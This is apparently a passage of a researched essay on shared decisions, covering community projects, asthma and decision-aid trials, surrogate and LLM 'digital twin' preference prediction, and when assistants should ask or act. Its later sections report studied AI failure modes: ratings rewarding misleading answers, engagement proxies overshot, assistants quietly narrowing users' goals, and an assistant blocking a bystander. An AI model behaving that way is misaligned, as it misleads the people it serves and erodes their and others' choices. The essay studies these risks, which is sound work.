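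Technical decisions can also determine who benefits. Khwaja counted a project's scale as technical, but the size of an irrigation channel may determine whose fields get water. The formula used to find poor households in the Indonesian payment experiment relied on a definition of poverty that residents didn't fully share, though it looked neutral. Officials who don't want to share a decision with residents can call it technical. Gonçalves warns that technical analysis could distort what residents voted for in participatory budgeting, and recommends that cities publish the criteria for ranking projects and let people debate them.

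Khwaja's own theory is a better guide than the labels. *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?* (Khwaja, 2004) treats the right to decide as a kind of property. People who take part in a decision can share information, but they also gain influence over it, which leaves the other side with less. An agency that loses influence over a design has less reason to put effort into it, and villagers who have no say in how a channel is run have less reason to look after it. On this theory, the side whose knowledge and effort matter most to the result should have the most influence.

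Who should decide can differ between parts of the same project. Villagers should have most of the say over whose land a well stands on, because they know the owners and have to live with the arrangement. The engineer should be able to rule out a site with unsafe water, even if the whole village voted for it.

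## Do patients do better when they share the decision?

A doctor knows which drugs control asthma and how often they fail, but the patient knows whether she will remember an inhaler twice a day and how much a side effect would bother her. It is also up to her to take the medicine at home. Researchers have randomly assigned patients to different ways of choosing a treatment, and some have recorded how much of the treatment patients took and how they fared.

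### Four steps in a consultation

In shared decision-making, the clinician and the patient exchange information and settle on a treatment plan that both accept. The clinician first says that there is a choice to make, since patients don't always realize this. The clinician then explains the options, including doing nothing where that is reasonable, and how likely each one is to help or harm. Next, the patient says what matters most to her, with prompting if necessary. Finally, they decide together.

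*Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* names two main models besides shared decision-making. In the paternalistic model the clinician decides, and in the informed model the clinician supplies the facts and the patient decides alone. Other approaches lie between the three, and a single consultation can move from one to another. For example, a patient might ask her doctor to decide and then object when she hears about the side effects.

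Even under the paternalistic model, patients can reject the doctor's decision by not using the inhaler, and the doctor may not find out until the next attack.

### An asthma trial with three groups

Many people with asthma neglect their controller medicine. They have to take it regularly to prevent symptoms, and it brings little immediate relief. Wilson, Strub and colleagues (2010) tested whether patients would take more of their medicine if they had a say in choosing the treatment. They randomly assigned 612 adults with poorly controlled asthma to usual care, a treatment decision made by a clinician, or one made by the clinician and patient together. All were patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

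*Shared decision-making for people with asthma* (Kew, Malik and colleagues, 2017) describes the care each group received. Patients in the usual-care group saw their doctors as before. Patients in the other two groups also had two meetings and three phone calls with a care manager, such as a nurse or pharmacist, who reviewed their asthma and taught them about it. In the clinician-decision group, the care manager then prescribed a suitable treatment and explained why. In the shared-decision group, the care manager showed patients all the treatments in the guidelines, asked about their goals and negotiated a plan with them.

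The researchers worried that negotiating might leave patients with a weaker treatment than the guidelines would give them, according to Veeva's *Does shared decision making improve adherence in asthma*, a registry entry for the trial. But patients who took most of a weaker treatment might still do better than those who took little of the best one. The household budgets posed the same problem.

Wilson and colleagues used pharmacy records to measure adherence, or how well patients followed through on a treatment. They divided the days' supply a patient collected in a year by 365, so someone who collected 219 days' supply scored 60 percent. The table gives the results for the first year.

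| Result | Usual care | Clinician decided | Shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to controller medicines | 46% | 59% | 67% |
| Adherence to long-acting drugs that open the airways | 40% | 41% | 51% |
| Controller medicine collected, in standard canisters | 5.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| Patients whose quality of life clearly improved | 56% | 61% | 70% |
| Asthma-related medical visits per person | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

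Patients who shared the decision did significantly better than those in usual care on adherence, quality of life, asthma control, lung function, and use of medical care and rescue inhalers. But they also received far more attention and teaching. The clinician-decision group received the same amount of both, and its adherence was 13 points higher than under usual care. Sharing the decision added another 8 points (p = 0.03). Comparing only the shared-decision and usual-care groups would therefore overstate the effect of sharing on adherence as 21 points instead of 8.

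The extra adherence had less effect on health. The shared-decision group did slightly better than the clinician-decision group on every clinical measure, including lung function, but Wilson and colleagues describe none of these differences as significant. Kew and colleagues do list one significant difference, in the odds of reporting no problems with asthma control, which were 1.6 times as high after a shared decision (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 2.4). One positive result among several measures could be due to chance, though a trial of this size could also miss modest benefits.

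If the benefit of a treatment rose in proportion to how much of it people took, the clinician's treatment would have to be about 14 percent better on paper to match the shared one:

0.67 ÷ 0.59 = 1.14

On average, patients who shared the decision don't seem to have negotiated a weaker treatment. They collected about 20 percent more controller medicine by dose than patients whose clinicians decided. Dividing the dose by adherence gives a rough estimate of what each plan called for, about 16 canisters a year for shared decisions and 15 for clinicians' decisions.

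### What the eight points include

The trial comes close to measuring the process effect, but it compared similar patients without keeping their treatments similar. Some patients may have negotiated a plan with fewer doses a day or an easier inhaler, and they might have followed that plan just as well if a clinician had prescribed it. Piątkowska, Marszałek and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making*, report that patients choosing an inhaler care about its price, how often they have to use it, whether it counts doses and how easy it is to carry. A care manager who never asks about these things could easily prescribe one that doesn't suit the patient.

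As with the self-chosen step goals, a cleaner test would give the same plan to similar patients who had no say in it, and would use the same staff in both groups. The asthma trial was designed to use different staff for each program, to keep one approach from influencing the other. The two programs had only 16 staff in total, so a few especially persuasive care managers could have produced part of the difference.

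Pharmacy records also don't show whether people inhaled the medicine they collected, so Kew and colleagues lowered their confidence in the adherence results. They considered the lack of blinding a bigger problem for quality of life and asthma control, because patients knew which group they were in and reported these outcomes themselves.

The benefit faded after the calls from care managers ended. In the second year, the groups no longer differed significantly in adherence, although the shared-decision group still collected somewhat more medicine by dose and used less rescue medicine than people in usual care. This fits poorly with the theory of autonomous motivation, which predicts that people will keep following a plan they endorse when nobody is checking on them. Perhaps people never fully adopted the reasons for the plan. Their asthma may also have changed, so that the plan they had agreed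 to no longer suited them.

Besides this trial, Kew and colleagues found only three randomized trials of shared decisions in asthma, all involving children, and the four were too different to combine. In one, pediatricians attended seminars on working in partnership with families. Parents rated these doctors as more reassuring and more helpful with their worries, but the children made almost as many emergency visits (0.65 each, compared with 0.67). Another trial enrolled only 33 of a planned 170 children.

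A Dutch survey of 396 people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is compatible with either a modest benefit from sharing decisions or none, so it does not clearly contradict the American result. *Shared decision making and medication adherence in patients with COPD and/or asthma* reports an odds ratio of 1.01 between sharing decisions and taking medicine fully, but this appears to be the ratio for a single point on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 45. For two patients 12 points apart, about one standard deviation, the odds would differ by 13 percent, with a margin of error from 11 percent lower to 27 percent higher.

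### What decision aids change

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of each option in a medical decision and helps patients work out which matter most to them. Someone with a worn-out knee might read how often surgery relieves pain and how long recovery takes, then rate how much pain relief and a short recovery matter to her.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 trials involving 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The trials covered 71 different decisions and compared decision aids with usual care, which sometimes included general information.

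The aids helped people understand their options. Knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100, and people were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They also had less decisional conflict, or uncertainty about what to choose. Scores for feeling uninformed fell by 10 points, and scores for being unclear about one's own values fell by 8. People were 28 percent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

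The most relevant result is that people who used a decision aid were 75 percent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this figure, which comes from 21 of the 209 trials. But it is direct evidence that people make different choices, closer to what they want, when someone explains the options and asks what matters to them.

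Researchers know little about whether patients who share the decision then carry it out more fully or end up healthier. Stacey and colleagues call for more research on adherence, and Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, notes that no trial measured the health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. For example, a woman may choose knee surgery because she wants to climb stairs again, but nobody checks a year later whether she can. Newer research has much the same focus. In *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for trials with cancer patients up to November 2025 and set out to examine the three outcomes named in the title.

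The aids made no difference to regret. That is reassuring for anyone who fears that patients will blame themselves for their choices. It is also a little surprising, because we might expect people to regret a choice less when it fits them better. Many patients may never learn how the other option would have turned out, and so have little reason to regret the one they chose.

Decision aids take up little of the clinic's time. Consultations took 1.5 minutes longer when the clinician and patient used the aid together, but they didn't take longer when the patient had used it beforehand. These figures exclude the time patients spent using the aid at home.

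Judging a decision aid by what people choose can be misleading. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found that decision aids considerably improved people's knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening, but did not significantly change how many went for screening. Some people may have decided to go and others to stay away, each for good reasons, which would leave the total unchanged and look like a failure to a health service that wanted more people to attend.

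### Getting clinicians to share

A decision aid can't ensure that a doctor listens to the patient. Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* covers 87 studies of methods such as clinician training, reminders and lists of questions for patients to ask. It concludes that the evidence is too weak for anyone to be confident that any of them work.

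Despite that weakness, the results show a gap between what outside observers saw and what patients reported. When researchers trained or prompted clinicians, observers saw about 0.7 standard deviations more sharing, but patients reported almost no change (0.03). When the programs involved both clinicians and patients, observers saw an increase of 1.1 and patients reported one of 0.13. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of measurement came from different studies, but clinicians may have learned to go through the steps without patients feeling any more involved.

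That would matter if the benefits depend on what patients notice, as the relational model of fair procedures implies. Shay and Lafata reviewed studies that measured both how much patients shared in decisions and how they fared afterwards. Sharing was associated with better results for 54 percent of outcomes about patients' feelings and understanding, 37 percent of those about their behavior and 25 percent of those about their health. Feelings and understanding improved mainly when patients themselves thought they had shared the decision.

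Most of those studies were observational, so satisfied patients may have rated their doctors highly on everything, including sharing decisions. We would also expect the lower figure for health if sharing helps, because health depends on many things besides how a patient and doctor chose the treatment. In type 2 diabetes, where a blood test measures the outcome objectively, researchers who pooled the available studies found no link between shared decisions and blood sugar control.

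### Giving patients the treatment they prefer

Patients may do better after sharing a decision simply because they are more likely to get a treatment they like. Preference trials test this possibility. In one design, researchers ask all patients which of two treatments they prefer, then randomly select some to choose their treatment. They randomly assign treatments to the rest, so only some of those patients get the one they preferred.

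Suppose the treatments are talking therapy and medication for depression. The table gives invented results for people who preferred therapy.

| How their treatment was settled | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| They chose therapy | 80% |
| The draw gave them therapy | 76% |
| The draw gave them medication | 62% |

People in the first two rows wanted the same treatment and got it, so the 4-point difference between them is the effect of choosing. Nobody in the last two rows chose, so the 14-point difference between them can't come from choosing. It may come from matching people to what they prefer, or therapy may be easier for everyone to stick with. Researchers can tell which from the people who preferred medication, who should be more likely to complete it if matching is responsible.

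Reviews of trials mostly compare patients who got their preferred treatment with patients who didn't, regardless of how the treatment was chosen. Windle and colleagues (2020) combined trials of psychological and social treatments for mental health problems. Patients who got the treatment they preferred were less likely to drop out and had better relationships with their therapists, but their symptoms did not reliably improve more than other patients' symptoms. *The Impact of Accommodating Client Preference in Psychotherapy* (Swift and colleagues, 2018) also reports less dropout, as well as somewhat better treatment results.

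These benefits could come entirely from patients getting a treatment that suits them. Someone who hates talking about her childhood may get little from therapy that requires it, and someone who fears side effects may stop taking pills at the first headache. Disappointment could add to the difference, since people who hoped for one treatment and got the other may give up sooner. The trials may also underestimate how much preferences matter, because people with strong preferences often refuse random assignment.

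Some researchers hope to predict the preferences of patients who are too ill to speak. An optimizer that could predict patients' preferences would gain the 14 points in the invented example but not the 4. It could also ask patients what they prefer, which is the third step of shared decision-making without the fourth.

### Patients who want a recommendation

According to a research review by AcademyHealth, an American health research organization, most patients want some role in medical decisions, and more do than in the past, but others prefer to leave the decisions to a doctor. Deciding can also be painful, as it was for the American parents who had to choose whether to end a baby's life support.

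Kassirer and colleagues found that people also tend to think less of an expert who leaves a hard choice to them. In one experiment, 196 people imagined asking a doctor which of two procedures to have. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a doctor who said the choice was theirs as less helpful (4.04 against 4.58) and less competent (4.68 against 5.08) than a doctor who recommended one of the procedures. They considered the two doctors equally ethical.

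The preference held in another experiment, where people read about both doctors and, 67.5 percent of the time, chose the one who gave a recommendation. But when Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach patients would favor, the physicians split about evenly. The preference also appeared with retirement plans. It occurred only when people found the decision difficult.

These participants were imagining a decision and didn't have to live with the result. The doctor who withheld an opinion was also following the informed model rather than sharing the decision. A clinician who shares a decision can still make a recommendation based on what the patient has just said. For example, the clinician might say, "You told me you can't take time off work, so I'd try the exercises first." This respects the patient's aims and gives her the guidance she asked for. The doctor who gave advice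 in the experiments offered a personal opinion instead, so the results may understate how much people would like a recommendation based on their own goals.

A patient's preferences can't change the answer to some questions. Piątkowska and colleagues describe a study that retested 613 Canadian adults diagnosed with asthma. Doctors ruled out asthma in a third of them. Sharing the choice of inhaler would not have helped those patients, who needed a better test. As with the wells in Bangladesh, an expert should determine what is medically possible, and the patient has the better claim to decide which of the possible results is worth the trouble.

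### Decision aids that use AI

An ordinary decision aid gives everyone the same odds, but AI can estimate them for a particular patient, which should improve the second step of a shared decision. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested such an aid with people considering a knee replacement. It combined information about the options, questions about the patient's preferences and a personal estimate of how the patient would do after surgery. People who used it made better-informed decisions, felt more involved and later reported better knee function than people who received only educational material. But the aid had several parts, so the trial can't show how much the AI's estimates contributed. AI systems have also improved a lot since then.

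A more capable system could take over the third step too, by asking follow-up questions that a doctor has no time for in a ten-minute appointment. It could learn that a patient skips her evening inhaler because she works nights, and suggest a once-daily treatment.

The same system could also narrow the choice before the patient knows she has one. In *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, Olenski (2026) observes that software may already determine which appointment a patient is offered and what a summary of her records leaves out. If a hospital's system lists three treatments and omits a fourth because it is expensive, the patient and her doctor can go through every step of a shared decision without discussing the treatment she would have chosen. Olenski argues that patients need to know when AI influences an important decision, and to be able to correct it and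 reach someone with the authority to reconsider.

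## Can an AI system know what people would choose?

An optimizer that makes decisions for people without consulting them has to predict what they want, or it may pick an option that suits someone else but not them. Doctors have relied on similar predictions for decades. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and left no instructions, doctors in most American states ask a relative to make the choice the patient would have made.

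### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

To test how well relatives can predict a person's treatment choices, researchers describe an imaginary illness, such as a coma after a stroke, to someone who can still answer and ask which treatments that person would want. They then ask a relative or chosen representative to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a 2006 review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people, in which the guesses were right about 68 percent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that accuracy was 79 percent for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58 percent for dementia.

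Being close to a patient seems to help surprisingly little in guessing what they would choose. Representatives chosen by the patient guessed no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes with them guessed no better than those who had not. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies in which such discussions helped. Several studies found that physicians guessed worse than relatives.

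Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based only on what most Americans want, with no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and relatives were right in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because the scenarios that suited the rule were easier.

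A high accuracy score can mean very little without a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs of patients and relatives, the relatives were 96 percent accurate about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so guessing that every patient did would have been right 97.5 percent of the time.

People's wishes also change. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Even a perfect record of patients' past wishes would therefore be wrong about what some of them want now.

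### Language models that imitate one person

An AI system can draw on far more information than a simple rule. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and surveys to predict each person's answers to questions it had not seen, about subjects such as politics, religion and family. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their answers were.

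The model was right 72.8 percent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Dividing one by the other gives 92 percent, which sounds close to perfect. But always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time, or 75 percent on the same measure. It is fairer to start from that baseline:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

Personal information therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between a generic guess and the person's own consistency. Age, gender, race and similar facts closed almost none of it, with an accuracy of 60.4 percent. When the model had only the interviews, removing 80 percent of each one lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

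Other attempts to build a "digital twin", a model that answers as a particular person would, have produced similar scores. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from more than 500 answers per person reached 71.7 percent accuracy, or about 88 percent of people's consistency with their own answers. The paper notes that such scores don't show how often a twin could replace asking the person.

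A system can match people's answers on average and still predict unusual people poorly. In one of the studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the digital twins' average score on a questionnaire was 3.573 and the real people's was 3.579, but the twins' scores varied less. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had low average error because they stayed close to what a typical person would say. An optimizer with this fault would serve ordinary households well but fail unusual ones, which lose the most from a standard plan.

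Predicting what people do with money has proved harder than predicting their opinions. Park and colleagues' participants also played games in which they could share or keep real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone. The model's predictions overstated how much people maximized their earnings.

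Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found some benefit from personal information. They asked 267 Americans to choose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Given a person's earlier choices, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 percent of the later ones. It predicted 71 percent when given only the written instructions, and 65 percent with no information about the person. A standard economic formula that estimated each person's attitude to risk did as well as the language model, at 75 percent.

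| What the predictor had to guess | Guess that ignores the individual | Prediction using personal knowledge | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes about life-saving treatment (Shalowitz and colleagues) | 78.5% | 78.4%, by relatives | Not measured |
| Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Choices between lotteries (Ellis and Huang) | 65% | 74% | Not measured |

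People were also poor at judging which agent was more accurate about them. When one of Ellis and Huang's agents was more accurate than the other, only 56 percent of participants chose it to act for them, which is not reliably better than chance.

Some ethicists want to train a model on a patient's messages and other digital records to predict treatment wishes if the patient loses the ability to decide. Supporters point out that relatives often guess these wishes wrong and find the task very stressful (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*). Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the records show what the patient wanted, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will fill the gap with what similar people want and make the prediction sound specific to the patient.

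Park and colleagues' results weaken the second half of that objection. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to only about one question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. The model did much better with the interviews than without them, so it can evidently learn something about a person from indirect evidence. But attitudes to religion and work are very different from a decision about a ventilator, and no one can check a prediction about an unconscious patient unless the patient was asked beforehand.

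### Why behavior misleads

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the model learned more from people's choices than from their instructions. But people don't always do what they would want to do on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

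Kleinberg and colleagues mathematically model an online platform that tries to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically watches the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

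A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self gets something out of each video, worth v on average, but gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video there is a chance q that this interest continues. Once it ends, the user gains nothing more but keeps watching for as long as the videos hook the impulsive self, which each one does with probability p. On average, this gives:

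videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.3, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos harder to resist. In the third column, nothing else about the videos changes. In the fourth, they also become more worthwhile, with v rising by 0.05 for each 0.1 increase in p.

| Chance that a video hooks the user (p) | Videos watched per visit | Value if the videos only get harder to resist | Value if they also get better |
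|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 14 | User quits | 3 |
| 0.88 | 17.3 | User quits | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.5, viewing increases from 10 videos to 11 in both cases. One group of users is worse off and the other is better off, but the platform can't tell which from viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform pushed any further, its most devoted users would suddenly delete the app.

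Viewing time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an optimizer uses in place of the real goal. In the fourth column, a little optimization helps, so the early results seem to confirm that the proxy works, but more optimization removes the whole gain. A more capable optimizer reaches the harmful range faster. Searching more options also makes the best score more likely to be a fluke, as in the refugee placement estimates.

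Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a browser tool working purely for the user would make the same mistake if it could learn only from the user's behavior. A budgeting agent would too. The couple's bank records show a restaurant every Friday and a takeaway most Tuesdays, but not that they treasure the restaurant meals and regret the takeaways.

### Systems that can ask

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are also a proxy. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes give high ratings to unhelpful answers that look good, which rewards a system for misleading them. Training a system to produce one highly rated reply also discourages it from asking what the person meant.

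They propose training AI systems with assistance games instead. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system work toward the same goal, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The system's score depends on how fully they reach the goal, not on what the person thinks of its work along the way. The system can raise its score by learning about the goal, which it does by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections.

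Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the building game Minecraft. The player knew what the finished house should look like, and the assistant had to infer the design from the player's actions, out of more than 10^400 possibilities. The assistant learned to predict both the design and the player's next moves, and used these predictions to plan its own. With a simulated player, it raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

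Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the method requires a good model of how people behave, since an assistant that misreads a player's moves will build the wrong house. A Minecraft player also has an exact plan to follow, and few couples have one for their finances.

The reason to ask comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a right choice is worth 10 to the couple, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs 1 in time and annoyance. If the system is 80 percent sure what they want:

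Acting: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Asking: 10 − 1 = 9

The system should ask when it is less than 90 percent confident. At 90 percent, acting and asking both yield 9. At 95 percent, acting yields 9.5 and asking still yields 9, so the system should act.

The break-even point rises when mistakes do damage. If a wrong choice leaves the couple 90 worse off, perhaps because the system bought flights they can't return, acting at 95 percent confidence yields only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The system should then act without asking only if it is more than 99 percent sure. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) argues that even when a shopping agent knows exactly which product a person wants, whether it should buy it also depends on whether the person can return it and whether the price is unusual for them. In a survey of 25,590 people that the paper cites, 74 percent would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent,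 but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself.

A rule like this depends on how well the system estimates its own accuracy. If a system's confidence is 95 percent but it is right only 80 percent of the time, it will act and get 8 when asking would have yielded 9. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that answered survey questions for people when its confidence was above 75 percent and otherwise asked them. Even with this fairly low threshold, people still had to answer about 48.9 percent of the questions.

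### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats a question only as a way to get information. But people may also carry out a plan more fully if they helped to choose it. Suppose the couple would follow 70 percent of a plan when the system asks them first and 60 percent when it doesn't, and that the benefit is proportional to how much they follow. At 95 percent confidence:

Acting: 9.5 × 0.6 = 5.7

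Asking: 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6

Asking is now better. Even a completely certain system would get only 10 × 0.6 = 6 by acting, the same as it would get by asking. A 10-point difference is smaller than the 13-point effect in the voting experiments at Brown, though the effect may be much smaller for someone who lives alone.

The calculation also assumes that people know the answer. If the couple would pick the right plan only 70 percent of the time, asking yields 7 − 1 = 6, and a system that was 80 percent sure would do better to act without asking. How the system asks matters too. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the model learned as much from two of a person's choices as from that person's written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. A budgeting agent might learn more by showing the couple two sample months and asking which they prefer than by asking for their priorities.

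Sometimes people can't answer because they haven't formed a preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe someone buying hiking boots for the first time. The shopper can state a size and a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the ground a boot can handle. People form some preferences only when they see examples, and others only after someone explains a technical point. When Saracay and colleagues questioned 25 people about buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants could then state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after hearing an explanation.

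Saracay and colleagues tested five AI models with simulated shoppers who learned in this way. Each model recommended five items after five turns of conversation. It succeeded only if the right item was among them and the shopper recognized it. When given all the preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of these conversations succeeded. No model had a success rate above 56 percent on any type of product. The models could find good items but taught shoppers too little to recognize them. Newer models may teach shoppers better.

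Even this test simplifies the problem, because each simulated shopper had one correct item from the start and only had to discover it. A real shopper might be happy with any of several boots and come to prefer one because of the examples the agent happened to show. In that case, even a better model would have no earlier preference to predict. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) suggests leaving the final choice to people in such cases, and delegating when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and little is at stake.

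### Fewer options than before

If people form preferences while dealing with an AI system, the system can change what they want as well as satisfy it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this makes it unsafe to build AI systems that aim only to do what people intend. They use "agency" to mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from, now and in the future, and being able to achieve them.

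They argue that such a system looks for recommendations that people will approve. People with simple, predictable goals are easier to please, so a system that can influence goals will tend to simplify them. It can do this without lying or seeking power. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. Unless the system's designers have told it to count lost options as a harm, nothing in its objective discourages this simplification.

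Mitelut and colleagues illustrated the argument with a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that pay equally well in the long run. The value the person places on each option drifts at random. Over 10,000 choices, the person usually kept choosing all four. They then added an assistant that recommended whatever the person seemed to value most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more attractive. This effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but it kept favoring the option already ahead, and eventually the person chose almost nothing else.

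The person also earned more reward with the assistant than without it, so a company that measured satisfaction would have counted this as a success. Limiting the assistant to the preferences the person had at the start slowed the loss but did not stop it. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want systems to score each action on two separate things:

score = expected approval + value of the options it leaves open

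They would give more weight to losing an option than to an equal gain elsewhere, so that a large benefit can't easily justify closing off part of someone's life.

The simulation shows that a small, steady influence can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that real recommendations work this way. Its designers assumed that each recommendation raises an option's value and that nothing, such as boredom, counteracts this effect. Losing options also isn't always harmful, since people who marry or train for a profession willingly give up many alternatives.

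It is also unclear who should decide which options are worthwhile. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and think AI systems will increasingly have to judge how actions affect people's agency, because people judge this badly. That gives an optimizer another measure of people's interests to maximize, with the same risk of error. Mitelut and colleagues accept that calculating these effects would be extremely demanding, and suggest checking recommendations against basic human rights as a practical substitute.

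### Training assistants to widen people's options

Some researchers avoid the problem of predicting goals by training assistants to increase people's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If two people are in locked rooms, the one with a key has more empowerment, even if she stays. Mathematically, empowerment is the amount of information that someone's actions provide about the future. If a person is equally likely to press any of four buttons, her choice carries two bits of information when each button opens a different door, and none when they all open the same door.

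Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to programming assistants, which often write a large block of code with one wrong assumption in the middle. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each piece of human-written code was, then trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

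For example, suppose the next three pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and the fourth has a probability of 0.3. The chance of guessing the first three correctly is about 0.77, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.23. With a cutoff of 0.5, the assistant would write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 percent more often and later deleted less of what they accepted. Ellis and colleagues did not have to ask people what they wanted or collect ratings. They see this as an advantage over assistants that keep asking questions, which can break a programmer's concentration.

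The method relies on predictable steps being unimportant, which is more plausible for code than for personal decisions. Most new employees accept the standard pension contribution, so an assistant trained this way might fill it in without asking and instead ask what color office chair they want. People would still make many decisions, but they would have little influence over the important ones.

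Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. In 27 to 56 percent of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities, an assistant trained to empower the user left the bystander with less influence than one that moved at random. Sometimes it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

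An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it was often worse than one trained on empowerment. When the assistants could move any box and freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 96 percent of grids, compared with 27 percent for the other. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. With less capable assistants, the two kinds of training gave similar results.

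Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to empower both people equally. In about half of the grids where the bystander had been losing influence, the bystander gained some, but the user reached fewer goals. The designers of a household agent would face the same trade-off, because keeping one partner's options open might mean reserving money or the car that the other was counting on. Even if the agent could predict what each partner would choose, its designers would still have to decide how to weigh one partner against the other.

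People also sometimes want fewer options. A couple who struggle to save may ask the bank to lock their money away until December. An assistant that only maximized empowerment would resist the request. To decide when to comply, it would need to tell a considered commitment from a passing mood, which again requires knowing what people want.

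## When people decide with AI, whose decision is it?

An AI system that is unsure what people want can work out a decision with them instead of predicting what they would decide. They then keep a say in the result and may carry it out more fully than a decision the system imposed. But they get these benefits only if they do some of the deciding. A couple could discuss a budget with an agent for an hour, approve every line and still end up with the budget the agent would have written without them.

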